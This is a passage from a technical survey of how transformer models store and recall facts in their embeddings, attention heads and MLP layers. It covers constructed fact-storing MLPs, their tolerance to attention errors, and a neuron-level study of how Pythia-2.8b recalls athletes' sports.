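If every fact has its own answer token, the MLP isn't needed. Each subject and each relation can have a code, and each answer's output vector can be its subject's code followed by its relation's code. Uniform attention then adds the subject's and relation's input vectors, and the sum points in the same direction as the right answer's output vector.

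Ravfogel and colleagues mainly studied the harder case, in which all relations share the same N possible answers, as in the example of Ann and Bob. Each relation pairs every subject with a different answer at random. The prompt is just the subject followed by the relation, without noise tokens. Their construction works as follows:

1. Each answer gets a code of 6 log₂ N entries, all 1 or −1. For any two different codes, the dot product is at most three quarters of a code's dot product with itself.
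2. The embedding of a subject consists of R blocks. Block 1 holds the code of its answer for relation 1, block 2 the code of its answer for relation 2, and so on. One further entry is zero.
3. The embedding of relation j is zero in all the blocks and has the number j in the last entry.
4. Uniform attention gives each token a weight of one half, and the value matrix doubles the vectors, so the head outputs the sum of the two embeddings.
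5. The MLP computes a penalty of 2|j − k| for each block k. The penalty is zero for the block that belongs to the relation and at least 2 for all the others.
6. For each entry v of block k, the MLP computes ReLU(v − penalty) − ReLU(−v − penalty). With no penalty, this is just v. With a penalty of 2 or more, both neurons are silent and the result is zero.

Only the block for the right relation survives, and the model outputs the answer whose code matches it best. Suppose that birthplace is relation 1 and workplace is relation 2, and shorten the codes to three entries, with (1, 1, −1) for Rome and (1, −1, 1) for Paris. If the prompt asks where Ann works, the MLP does the following:

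| Block in Ann's embedding | Code | Penalty | First neuron of each pair | Second neuron of each pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace (Rome) | 1, 1, −1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Workplace (Paris) | 1, −1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 1 |

The MLP has two hidden layers, one for the penalties and one for the selection, and each needs on the order of R log N neurons. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the model stores 65,536 facts, but the selecting layer has only 2,304 neurons. The facts are stored in the embedding table rather than in these neurons, and according to Ravfogel and colleagues, the total number of parameters is similar to that of earlier constructions. The advantage of using the table is that the model looks up only one row for each token, whereas it has to run the whole MLP every time.

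### Selecting with attention heads instead

Attention can also make this selection without an MLP. This version has R heads, one for each relation, and head k can copy only block k. The relation token is at the current position, so it determines the queries. If the relation is k, head k attends to the subject and copies the right code. All the other heads use the relation token itself as a sink. Its blocks are empty, so these heads add nothing.

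As in the Michael Jordan construction, one token determines how much attention the other gets. Here the attention weights depend on the relation, whereas in the MLP version they are always the same and the neurons respond to the relation. The embeddings need only 6 log₂ R additional entries to hold a code for the relation.

A third version uses two heads per layer and 1 + log₂ R layers. The first layer copies all the blocks to the relation token's position. Each later layer uses one binary digit of the relation's number and subtracts the blocks of all relations whose numbers differ in that digit. This halves the number of remaining blocks at each layer until only one is left. In each of these later layers, one head subtracts while the other stays inactive by attending to a beginning-of-sequence token.

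### What the trained models did

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. They kept attention uniform in these experiments and report that learned attention gave similar results. The MLP had a single hidden layer of GELU neurons.

With learned embeddings, a residual stream of 128 entries was enough to memorize every fact, even with 16 relations. When the embeddings stayed fixed at their random starting values, 16 relations required 512 entries. With eight relations, the number of entries needed for 95% accuracy grew logarithmically with the number of subjects when the embeddings were learned, and as a power of the number of subjects when they were fixed.

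The construction needs 1,153 entries for 16 relations, so the trained models stored the same information in about a ninth of the space. They can't have had a separate block of that size for every relation, but they kept the answers in a form that is almost as simple. For each relation, one linear map from the subject's embedding to the answer's vector identified the right answer almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the map. With random embeddings, the same method did no better than chance.

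Two interventions tested whether the MLP selects an answer from the subject's vector. In the first, the researchers changed the part of a subject's vector that represented its answer to one relation. The model's output changed to match for that relation and mostly stayed the same for the others. In the second, they froze the MLP, invented a new set of random facts and calculated subject embeddings to represent the new answers. The model recalled a substantial share of the new facts without further training. An MLP that had memorized the old facts should have failed, so this is strong evidence that the MLP had learned a general way to select answers.

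The mistakes made by models that were too small also fit this explanation. A model with 48 entries answered 59% of the questions correctly, and in 84% of its errors it gave a true fact about the right subject but for the wrong relation. Random guessing would produce such an error 0.37% of the time. In a model with random embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%.

The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps from the vector at a subject's last token to the output vector of the answer in five models with 0.5 billion to about 14 billion parameters, and found a clear signal in all five. In three of the models, they repeated the test on human-curated facts that the model knew, averaging the vectors over all the subject's tokens. These maps ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing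 the most common answer. In both tests, the maps usually worked best in the second half of the network, so deeper models seem to build these vectors over many layers. This shows that the information is available in a form that a linear map can read, but not that later MLPs select from it.

### Finding the relation from examples

In both tasks so far, the prompt names the relation. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that only give examples of it, such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?" The model has to output the relation, here nationality, before the answer.

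The experiment uses an MLP built to store all the facts and kept fixed. It has three neurons for every possible pair of a subject and an answer, and each neuron squares its pre-activation. Given the sum of any two parts of a fact, the MLP returns the third. For example, when the inputs are "Curie" and "nationality", the neuron that matches both and writes "Poland" has a pre-activation of 2 and an activation of 4. Neurons that match only one input have an activation of 1.

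In the theoretical analysis, training can change only 13 numbers, the attention scores for each position in the two steps. Fine-tuning therefore changes only how much of each token the MLP receives and adds no facts.

The first step is harder than it looks, because the MLP receives a single sum of the example tokens. Suppose that some other relation links Einstein to England and Newton to Germany. If all four tokens have the same attention weight, the sum is equally compatible with both relations. Let a₁ to a₅ be the weights on Einstein, Germany, Newton, England and Curie. The logits of the two relations are

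right relation: (a₁ + a₂)² + (a₃ + a₄)² + a₅²

swapped relation: (a₁ + a₄)² + (a₂ + a₃)² + a₅²

and the difference between them is 2(a₁ − a₃)(a₂ − a₄). Weights of 0.25 on all four example tokens give both relations a logit of 0.5. With weights of 0.4 on Einstein and Germany and 0.1 on Newton and England, the right relation gets 0.68 and the swapped one still gets 0.5. Equal weights within each pair, and different weights across pairs, tell the MLP which answer belongs to which subject. The relative weights therefore carry information that isn't in the list of tokens.

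Huang and colleagues proved that training finds this pattern in the smallest case, with three subjects. Gradient descent first moves attention away from Curie and the end-of-sequence token, until the four example tokens have equal weights. It then gets stuck because neither pair has an advantage. A small random change to the scores breaks the tie, and one pair ends up with more attention. For larger sets of facts, they proved that the number of training prompts needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In the experiments, eight prompts were often enough for high accuracy.

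In the second step, the relation is the current token and reaches the MLP through the residual path, so attention only has to supply Curie. The logit of Curie's nationality exceeds that of Einstein's by 2(1 + a₇)(a₅ − a₁), where the weights are those of the second step and a₇ is the relation token's weight on itself. The answer is right as long as Curie gets more attention than either Einstein or Newton.

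The researchers also tried MLPs that had learned the facts through training. They trained the whole transformer to complete facts from any two of their parts, then froze the MLP and fine-tuned all the query and key weights. The same pairwise pattern appeared in the first step, with either two or three examples in the prompt. The learned memory thus seems to need the same kind of input as the constructed one, although similar attention patterns don't prove that the neurons work alike.

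### When noise tokens take attention

Noise tokens lower a head's attention weights on the subject and the relation, even if the head copies nothing from the noise tokens, but they don't change the ratio between the two weights. Suppose one head gives the subject and the relation equal scores, and gives every noise token a score 5 lower. With 29 noise tokens, the subject and the relation together get 91% of the attention. With 1,000, they get 23%, still split equally. To keep the total from falling, the gap between the scores would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of noise tokens.

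None of the three papers tests how a lower total affects its construction, but we can derive the effect from their formulas if we assume that the noise tokens add nothing and that all the relevant weights shrink by the same factor m.

| Construction | Is the right answer still on top? |
|---|---|
| Facts in the attention layer | Yes |
| Facts in an MLP with polynomial neurons | Not guaranteed |
| Facts in the embeddings, MLP selects | No, even for small losses |
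| Facts in the embeddings, R heads select | Yes |
| Relation inferred from examples, constructed MLP | Yes, but with less confidence |

When the attention layer stores the facts, all the logits shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The ratio between the two heads' attention weights matters more. With the largest errors the proof allows, the right answer is certain to have the highest logit only if one head's weight on the subject is between two thirds and one and a half times the other head's weight on the relation. The version with R heads is simpler because its one active head outputs a scaled-down copy of the right code.

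Polynomial neurons combine different powers of their input, and these powers shrink at different rates. The part of the output that identifies the right answer depends on a high power of m, so it can shrink faster than the random errors.

The MLP that selects a block fails because it depends on the relation's exact numerical value. If uniform attention also covers one noise token, the weights on the subject and the relation each fall from a half to a third, so every entry shrinks to two thirds of its proper size. Relation 3 then has the value expected for relation 2, and the model returns the subject's answer for relation 2 instead. For relation 16, losing just over 3% of the attention is enough to turn off the correct block.

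A different code for the relation would prevent this. Each relation would have its own entry, which subtracts 2 from the neurons in every block except the one for that relation. These neurons need no bias, so m multiplies their whole pre-activation and can't change its sign. The code works as long as the relation gets more than half as much attention as the subject. This MLP needs only one hidden layer and still has on the order of R log N neurons. Normalizing the attention output on its own would also remove m, but the original thresholds would have to change to suit the normalized vectors.

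In the model that infers the relation, the first step's logits are sums of squared weights, so halving the weights divides the gap between the two relations by four. In the example above, the gap falls from 0.18 to 0.045. Huang and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature of 0.05 before the softmax, so the odds in favor of the right relation fall from about 37:1 to 2.5:1.

A trained MLP may be more sensitive than the constructed one to the absolute attention weight on the subject. In the second step, the models with trained MLPs also attended to the end-of-sequence token, which carries no information about the fact. Huang and colleagues believe that this adjusts the amount of the subject that attention adds to the relation from the residual path. If so, the absolute weight matters in these models because the residual path always supplies the relation at full strength.

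## Feed-forward layers built to store facts

Some of the constructions in the previous section give a wrong answer as soon as noise tokens receive a few per cent of the attention. It is hard to measure how exact the attention output must be in an ordinary trained model, because nobody knows in advance which input vector the MLP needs. A Stanford group, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), avoided this problem in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* by building MLPs with known contents. They put such an MLP into a one-layer transformer, froze it and trained the rest of the model to use it.

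### Testing whether the model uses its MLP

Each fact links a key token to a value token, such as "France" to "Paris". The prompt contains one key with 8 to 16 junk tokens on either side, and the model has to output the value at the end. An MLP stores a fact if, given the exact vector for the key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value's vector than with any other value's.

A model can do well on this task without using the MLP, because the attention layer can memorize facts too. Dugan and colleagues therefore measure fact-adaptive accuracy. After training, they replace the MLP with one that stores different facts, for example one that maps "France" to "Tokyo", and test the model on the new facts without further training. If the attention weights had memorized "Paris", the model would still answer "Paris".

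In a follow-up paper, *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) also measured accuracy on the original facts, without the swap. By this measure, most of their models stored two to eight times as many facts for the same number of MLP parameters as they did with the swap. They conclude that the attention layer was helping to memorize. Part of the difference may come from the pass mark, which was 99% without the swap and 100% with it.

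### What the four changes do to the neurons' input

Dugan and colleagues made four changes to the transformer, which together raised fact-adaptive accuracy above 99%:

1. They used the same embeddings for the transformer and the MLP. The MLP's key for "France" is the token's own embedding, scaled to length 1. Attention only has to copy the token, not translate it into another form.
2. They removed the residual connections. This deletes the own-token term from the pre-activation formula. It also closes the path by which attention could write an answer without going through the MLP.
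3. They froze the RMSNorm before the MLP. It now scales the vector to length 1 and keeps its direction, whereas learned gains could stretch some entries and turn the vector away from the stored keys.
4. They fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices to the identity. The head then outputs a plain weighted average of the token vectors, and training can't store facts by changing what the head copies.

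With all four changes, and leaving out any bias, the dot product of a neuron's input weights w with its input is

z = w · (Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ) / ‖Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ‖

where xᵢ is the vector of the token at position i and the bars denote length. Training can now affect the neurons' input mainly through the attention weights, and only the ratios between those weights matter. The junk tokens aren't empty sinks, however. The head copies their vectors like any others, so attention to them turns the input away from the key.

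In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), a blog post about this work, the researchers say they expect that some of these constraints can be relaxed.

### An MLP with random gates

*Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (Dugan and colleagues, 2025) uses a gated MLP, in which a neuron's activation is σ(g · x) (the gate) times a · x. The post introduces the method with keys that have a 1 in one entry, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. Suppose three neurons have ReLU gates, and each gate reads a different entry. For the key (1, 0, −1), only the first gate is open. If the first neuron has a = (0, −5, −7), its activation is 7. For the key (1, −1, 0), its activation is 5. The position of the 1 selects the neuron and the position of the −1 determines its activation, much as in the selector construction for token pairs.

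Ordinary embeddings don't have this form, so the general method draws the gate weights at random. With these fixed, the output is linear in the other weights, and solving a system with one equation per key gives their values. This produces only one number per key, so producing a whole value vector this way would require a separate set of neurons for every entry of the residual stream. Dugan and colleagues instead give each value a short code, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of values, and use the output weights to expand the code into a full vector. The expanded vector isn't exactly the value's own vector, but the right value still gets the highest score.

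For well-spread embeddings, the number of parameters in the constructed layer grows in proportion to F log F, where F is the number of facts it stores. The parameter count of trained MLPs grows at the same rate but is about 20 times smaller.

### Why storing a fact is not enough

The equations determine the MLP's output for the exact keys but not for vectors near them, and attention rarely outputs an exact key. Dugan and colleagues found that MLPs that store more facts can be harder for a transformer to use. They rescaled the embeddings to spread them more evenly before training an MLP on them. With more rescaling, the MLP stored more facts, but the transformer retrieved a smaller share of them. This share also tended to be smaller when the MLP had a higher Lipschitz constant, a measure of how much the output can change for a small change in the input. Dugan and colleagues suspect that a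 sensitive MLP makes the attention layer harder to train.

Another explanation is that small errors in the attention output change the answer. Garcia and colleagues tested this by freezing a trained attention layer and inserting separately trained MLPs of different widths, each trained on 2,048 facts. The margin of a fact is the right value's score minus the highest wrong value's score. An MLP stores every fact once its smallest margin is above zero, but the transformer's accuracy lagged until that margin was well above zero. Difficulty in training the attention layer can't explain this lag, because that layer was the same throughout.

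A similar problem appeared in a model that completed sentences about books and their authors. One trained MLP predicted every author correctly when given the exact keys, but was only about 90% accurate inside the transformer. An MLP trained to reproduce each author's whole vector, rather than just to rank the right author first, reached 99.8% in the transformer.

### How the Hebbian construction stores and matches a key

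Garcia and colleagues' own construction needs no training and no system of equations. Its name comes from Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. The weights are set as follows:

1. Draw two input vectors, a and g, at random for each neuron. The neuron's activation for an input x is (a · x)(g · x), with no ReLU or GELU.
2. Calculate every neuron's activation for every key.
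3. For each neuron, multiply its activation for each key by the vector of the matching value, and add up the results. The sum, up to a constant factor, is the neuron's output vector.

When a query q arrives, the MLP's output is

Σᵢ K(kᵢ, q) vᵢ

where kᵢ is the key of fact i, vᵢ is its value vector, and K is the similarity between the neurons' activations for the key and for the query. Averaged over the random weights, (a · k)(a · q) equals k · q. The same is true of g, so K is approximately (k · q)², and the approximation improves with more neurons.

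An exact key has a similarity of about 1 with itself. Two unrelated keys of length 1 in a 128-dimensional residual stream have an average similarity of 1/128, or about 0.008. The output is therefore mostly the right value's vector, plus a little of every other value's vector. These small contributions point in different directions and largely cancel.

Almost every neuron in this MLP has a nonzero activation for every key. The right answer depends on the pattern across the whole layer, and no single neuron corresponds to a particular fact. By contrast, the MLP that Huang and colleagues built uses three neurons per subject-answer pair, so it would need 3 million neurons for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers.

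For randomly and evenly spread embeddings, Garcia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the smallest margin is at least about

1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the width of the residual stream and C is a constant. To keep the margin positive, the number of parameters, which is proportional to md, must grow as F log F. No method can do better than this rate if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. The construction needs somewhat more precise parameters as F grows, which adds another logarithmic factor to the total number of bits.

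### When a competing key wins

Suppose that the MLP stores "France" with "Paris" and "Japan" with "Tokyo". The two keys have length 1 and are at right angles, as are the two values, and there are enough neurons to make K an exact square. The prompt mentions both countries, but the model should answer for France. If attention gives France a share p and Japan the rest, then after normalization the scores are

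Paris: p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Tokyo: (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With 60% of the attention on France, Paris scores 0.69 and Tokyo 0.31. Squaring increases the advantage of the larger share. Tokyo scores higher than Paris only when Japan gets more than half of the attention.

An MLP with many other facts is less forgiving. Suppose that their interference adds c to Tokyo's score relative to that of Paris, and treat c as fixed, although it really varies with the query. The margin for the exact key is then 1 − c, and Tokyo wins when

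p / (1 − p) < √((1 + c) / (1 − c))

| Margin with the exact key | Share of attention at which Japan wins | Distance between the input and France's key at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 9% | 0.10 |

All four MLPs store the fact, but the last one already gives the wrong answer when Japan gets a tenth of the attention.

Junk tokens do less damage than a competing key. Suppose the remaining attention is spread equally over 16 junk tokens, whose vectors are at right angles to each other and to the keys. They don't add to Tokyo's score, and the average of many unrelated vectors is short. With half the attention on junk, the similarity to France's key is still 0.94. Even at a margin of 0.02, Tokyo wins only when the junk tokens get more than 36%. The error in the attention output therefore depends on which tokens receive the remaining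 attention as well as how much they receive.

### How much error the MLP tolerates

Garcia and colleagues measure the error as the distance between the vector that reaches the MLP and the exact key, taking the worst case over all prompts. They proved that, with high probability, the MLP still retrieves every fact if this error is at most

(c₀ / L) √(d / (F log F))

Here c₀ is a constant that depends on the guaranteed margin, and L limits how fast the similarity K can change with the query. The post *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* shortens this to √(d / (F log F)). The formula describes how the tolerance scales but doesn't give a usable number for a particular model. It is also only a sufficient condition, so a larger error won't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

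If d and L stay the same, storing four times as many facts roughly halves the guaranteed tolerance. Adding neurons can offset this only up to a point, because it raises the guaranteed margin only to about 1. More exact attention can also offset it. When junk tokens receive only a small share of the attention, the error is roughly proportional to that share, and raising the key's score by 0.69 relative to theirs roughly halves the error. A fairly small change in attention scores can therefore compensate for a fourfold increase in facts, provided that the query and key matrices can still separate keys from junk.

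Two experiments agree with parts of this account. In an MLP with 256 facts, the smallest margin fell linearly as the researchers moved the queries away from the keys. In the trained attention layers, the error grew as the number of junk tokens increased from 2 to 16. The F log F storage rate therefore carries over to the whole transformer only if attention stays exact enough as the number of facts grows.

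### Comparing constructed and trained MLPs

The most efficient version of the Hebbian construction calculates the input weights from the keys and values by least squares instead of drawing them at random. On its own, the resulting MLP needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained one to store the same facts, but 10 to 104 times fewer than the construction by Nichani and colleagues. Inside a transformer, it needs at most three times as many as a trained MLP. The gap may be smaller there because a trained MLP also needs extra neurons for a safe margin.

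The construction proves that an MLP can store facts at the best possible rate and tolerate inexact keys without a neuron for each fact. Training could find quite different weights, and the remaining gap suggests that it finds more efficient ones.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that a trained MLP is exactly a Hebbian memory, once the similarity K corrects for correlations between the neurons. Its output for any input is a sum of its outputs for a set of stored inputs, each weighted by how similar that stored input is to the current one. But the proof takes whatever the MLP outputs as the stored values, right or wrong. It requires only that the activations vary enough across the stored inputs, which can also be true of an untrained MLP with random weights. The theorem therefore gives another way to write an MLP, but it is not evidence that training stores facts by the Hebbian recipe.

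There is better evidence that a trained MLP can work as a replaceable store of facts. In the model of books and authors, Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of 16,384 facts by training a new MLP on the revised list and swapping it in. They scored the edited model on the changed facts, rephrased questions about them and the unchanged facts. The combined score was 0.999, compared with 0.550 for the best of three methods that edit existing weights. This model had frozen attention values, no residual connections and a separate component for ordinary language, so the result may not hold for a standard language model.

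To test the construction on less artificial vectors, the researchers recorded the inputs and outputs of a middle MLP in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, while it processed Wikipedia text. They treated each input as a key and the matching output as its value, and built Hebbian MLPs for up to 16,384 such pairs. The number of parameters needed for 98% recall still grew roughly as F log F. The construction can therefore handle the unevenly spread vectors found in a real model. However, the researchers used only the vectors from Qwen's MLP and didn't examine how Qwen's own neurons turn inputs into outputs.

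## Recalling an athlete's sport in Pythia

Researchers who build an MLP themselves know which input vector retrieves which fact, but in a pretrained model they have to work this out from the weights. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is probably the most thorough attempt to do this at the level of single neurons. It examines how Pythia-2.8b recalls which sport an athlete plays.

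Pythia-2.8b has 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers, numbered from 0, with about 10,000 neurons in each MLP. It is small by today's standards but far larger than the toy models described above, some of which had only 16 neurons. The team chose it because it was the smallest model that could name the right sport for a large number of athletes.

The team wanted to study superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons. Facts about people seemed suitable because models store many of them and often can't tie a fact to a single token, since people share names. "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith" have to lead to different facts.

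### The task

Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The answer was always baseball, basketball or American football, so the golf example didn't favour any of them.

The team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, so the full model is right about all of them. Some could still be lucky guesses. Random guesses for 1,000 unknown athletes would be right about 333 times, and the 50% threshold was meant to keep most of these out.

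### Finding where the model stores the answer

Google DeepMind used patching to measure how much each head and MLP layer at the last position directly affected the logits of the sports. Only a few heads had much effect. They mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token or a line break. The sport must therefore already be present in the residual stream at the name.

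One of these heads, in layer 19, was consistently important only for baseball players, and another, in layer 22, only for basketball players and some baseball players. So at this late stage, which heads matter depends on the sport the model has already retrieved.

Head 20 in layer 16 was the most important head. It copies the sport to the last position. It also attends from the name back to the name and writes a signal there that other heads use. Combining the head's value and output matrices with the output vectors for the three sports gave a linear readout directly from the model's weights. When this readout replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

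The same readout worked on earlier layers. It was right about 90% of the time after layer 6 and improved little after about layer 8. The team concluded that the MLPs up to layer 6 look up the sport and later ones mainly strengthen the signal.

### Reducing the lookup to two name vectors

The lookup worked almost as well when the model received only the beginning-of-sequence token and the name. Replacing the output of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with its average over the dataset also did little damage. But removing the attention in layer 0 or layer 1, which bring the parts of the name together, had a catastrophic effect.

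| Version of the model | Accuracy after layer 15 | Accuracy after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout only | 98% | about 90% |
| Name alone, no attention from layer 2 | 94% | 85% |
| MLP layer 1 also removed | 90% | 81% |

MLP layer 1 seems instead to help the later heads detect that the name belongs to an athlete, which affects whether they attend to it. The layer has little effect on which sport they extract from the name.

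In each layer of Pythia, unusually, attention and the MLP take the same vector as input, and the model adds both outputs afterwards. A head therefore can't influence the MLP in its own layer. MLP layer 0 receives only the embedding of the current token, so it works as a second embedding table.

For names of two tokens, the team could also freeze the attention patterns of layers 0 and 1 at their average values, again with little further loss. The vector that enters MLP layer 2 at the surname is then

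x = v(surname) + u(first name) + constant

Here v is the surname's embedding plus its output from MLP layer 0. The vector u is what the heads in the first two layers copy from the first name, multiplied by their average attention weights. The constant comes from the beginning-of-sequence token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector, and the readout of that vector gives the right sport 86% of the time.

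Attention is thus essential, but it doesn't have to vary from name to name. It supplies the first name in a roughly constant proportion, and the MLPs detect the combination, much as in the one-layer models with uniform attention. The experiment doesn't show how large that proportion has to be, because the team reports results only for the average weights. But lower weights would shrink the first name's contribution relative to that of the surname, which arrives through the residual path.

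### Two hypotheses about the lookup

In this reduced model, the input to a neuron in MLP layer 2 is a number for the first name plus a number for the surname, apart from the constant, the bias and the LayerNorm scale. The name-pair argument therefore implies that a neuron that fires for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan will generally also fire for at least one of Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan. The team considered two ways around this.

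The first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, is that the MLPs do the whole lookup in one step. Each neuron would recognize several athletes, and each athlete would activate a different set of neurons. Each neuron would also fire on some mixed names, but these errors would differ between neurons, so they would largely cancel while the correct facts added up across the set. All the neurons that recognize Michael Jordan would write every fact the model has stored about him.

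The second hypothesis, hash and lookup, has two stages. A hash function gives unrelated outputs even for similar inputs. The first few MLPs would do something similar by turning each name into a vector nearly at right angles to that of every other name, including names that share a token with it. Later layers would hold the facts and look them up. For example, a neuron whose input weights are the sum of the vectors of all baseball players would fire for them and for hardly anyone else. Hashing requires no knowledge of the athletes, so it should work equally well for famous and unknown names, and even random weights should do it reasonably well.

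### Evidence against a single step

If every neuron read the name directly and wrote the answer directly, the five MLPs could work without using each other's output. Google DeepMind tested this by cutting the connection between each pair of MLP layers while leaving their connections to the later heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the team cut connections from layer 2. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, but not all versions. For example, layer 2 might always double the surname's vector, and later layers might have adapted to that.

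A second test used nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his shirt number, the first word of his college's state and the film *Space Jam*. The team replaced the activation of each neuron in layers 2 to 6 with its average, one neuron at a time, and recorded the effect on each fact. If the same neurons wrote all the facts, a neuron that mattered for one should matter for the others. The correlations between the effects on different facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances.

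The third test asked where the combination of first name and surname arises. For each neuron, the team computed its non-linear excess:

activation for Michael Jordan − average for other Jordans − average for other Michaels + average for names with neither

The excess is zero if the activation is just a number for the first name plus a number for the surname. It is positive if the neuron responds specifically to the combination. Take the neuron ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) from an earlier section:

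| | Michael Jordan | Other Jordans | Other Michaels | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This neuron computes the combination itself, so the excess appears only after the ReLU. A neuron that passes on a combination computed by earlier neurons already has the excess in its pre-activation.

The team multiplied the increase in excess at each neuron's GELU by the neuron's direct effect on the readout, then summed over all neurons. For the median athlete, the sum was about 23% of the total excess in the readout. If the single-step hypothesis were right, it would have been close to 100%. Most of the signal must therefore pass through neurons that use the output of earlier neurons.

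The team warns against relying too heavily on this result because it rests on differences between differences and on several subjective choices about which neurons to count. But other reasonable choices gave similar results, and the three tests support the same conclusion. I would put most weight on the test of the nine facts because it is the simplest, although it concerns only one athlete.

### A baseball neuron

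Although the lookup was spread across many neurons, a few stood out. For example, a randomly chosen baseball player activated neuron 6045 in layer 5 more strongly than a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing this neuron at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

The Pythia neuron strengthens a signal that is already there. Its input weights point partly in the same direction as its output weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.46, and they also overlap with the direction that the readout uses for baseball. In the models that Oh and colleagues trained, most neurons did the opposite and partly cancelled the signal that activated them. But the Pythia neuron does more than amplify. After the team removed the overlapping directions from its input weights, the neuron still ranked a baseball player above another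 athlete 83% of the time.

Nor does it respond only to baseball. On Wikipedia text, it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

### Evidence on hashing

To test whether the early layers only hash the name, the team trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer, using 80% of the names, and tested it on the rest. If the layers only hashed, accuracy on the unseen names should be no better than chance. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly across the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 that was partly due to the baseball neuron. There was no sharp boundary between a hashing stage and a lookup stage.

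Even the sum of the two name vectors, before any lookup, gave about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. For some names, one token is evidently enough to identify the sport. Anthropic researchers saw signs of this when they used learned features to study similar prompts in a March 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Features that respond to the ends of names mattered for "Michael Jordan" and "Babe Ruth" but not for "Serena Williams", perhaps because the model had linked tennis to "Serena" alone. For athletes like this, no neuron has to recognize a combination of tokens, so averages over all athletes may understate how much computation the others require.

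Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, as early as layer 1. Pure hashing would treat both alike.

The best evidence for hashing comes from swapping surnames. If an MLP were linear, the midpoint between its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between the two midpoints and divided it by the distance for unrelated unknown names. A result of 0 means the MLP fully preserves the sum, and 1 means the mixed names are no closer than random ones. Most of the MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7. With their weights randomly shuffled, they scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training has made them better at separating names that share tokens. In the residual stream, which still contains the original sum, the score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

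This shows that the layers do something like hashing, but not that hashing is their main task. The team rejected the strict version of hash and lookup but thought a looser version might be partly true, in which early layers hash names while also adding some information about the sport. The looser version is very hard to test because it is compatible with almost any gradual improvement.

In one experiment, the team removed from each athlete's vector everything that could be written as a combination of the other athletes' vectors. The baseball neuron still ranked baseball players higher about 60% of the time, against 50% for chance. This may not mean that the neuron uses information specific to each athlete. The vectors are noisy, so 1,500 of them don't capture a shared baseball direction exactly, and some of that direction may remain after the removal.

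### Why the team stopped short of the neurons

After six or seven person-months of work, Nanda and colleagues had a good account of the circuit but not of how the neurons in layers 2 to 6 carry out the lookup. They argue that there may be little more to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett played baseball, so the model has to memorize each fact. A model that solves a problem by a general rule has to compute intermediate steps that researchers can look for, but a model that memorizes has no such steps. Its intermediate vectors needn't represent anything meaningful beyond the names themselves and a rough early version of the answer.

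The team had no more success with small MLPs trained on random labels for pairs of integers, even though the researchers knew all the data. This makes it less likely that Pythia's size was the only obstacle. The Pythia study was also limited because it used 1,500 facts to explain about 50,000 neurons, so many different explanations could fit.

A reader suggested retraining layers 2 to 6 so that the model recalls a different sport for one athlete, then checking which weights had changed. Nanda replied that this can't distinguish changing the stored fact from adding a new fact elsewhere that cancels the old one.

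The team instead recommended treating the early MLPs as a "multi-token embedding", a table that gives each known name a vector, as an ordinary embedding table does for each token. Researchers could then study what these vectors contain and how later layers use them. An experiment on ordinary text partly supported this view. The team removed all but the last few tokens of context and compared the residual stream with its original value. It changed less in early layers than in later ones, but even in layer 0 the cosine similarity was often below 0.95, so the early layers don't depend on nearby tokens alone.

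In a later review, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches, but he still considered the circuit analysis one of the more trustworthy studies of factual recall.

### How an MLP changes what the heads wrote

The Pythia study focused on the athlete's name. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) examined the last position, where the model produces the answer. Its main example was GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Head 8 in layer 9 attends to the country and copies it to the last position, along with some information about its capital.

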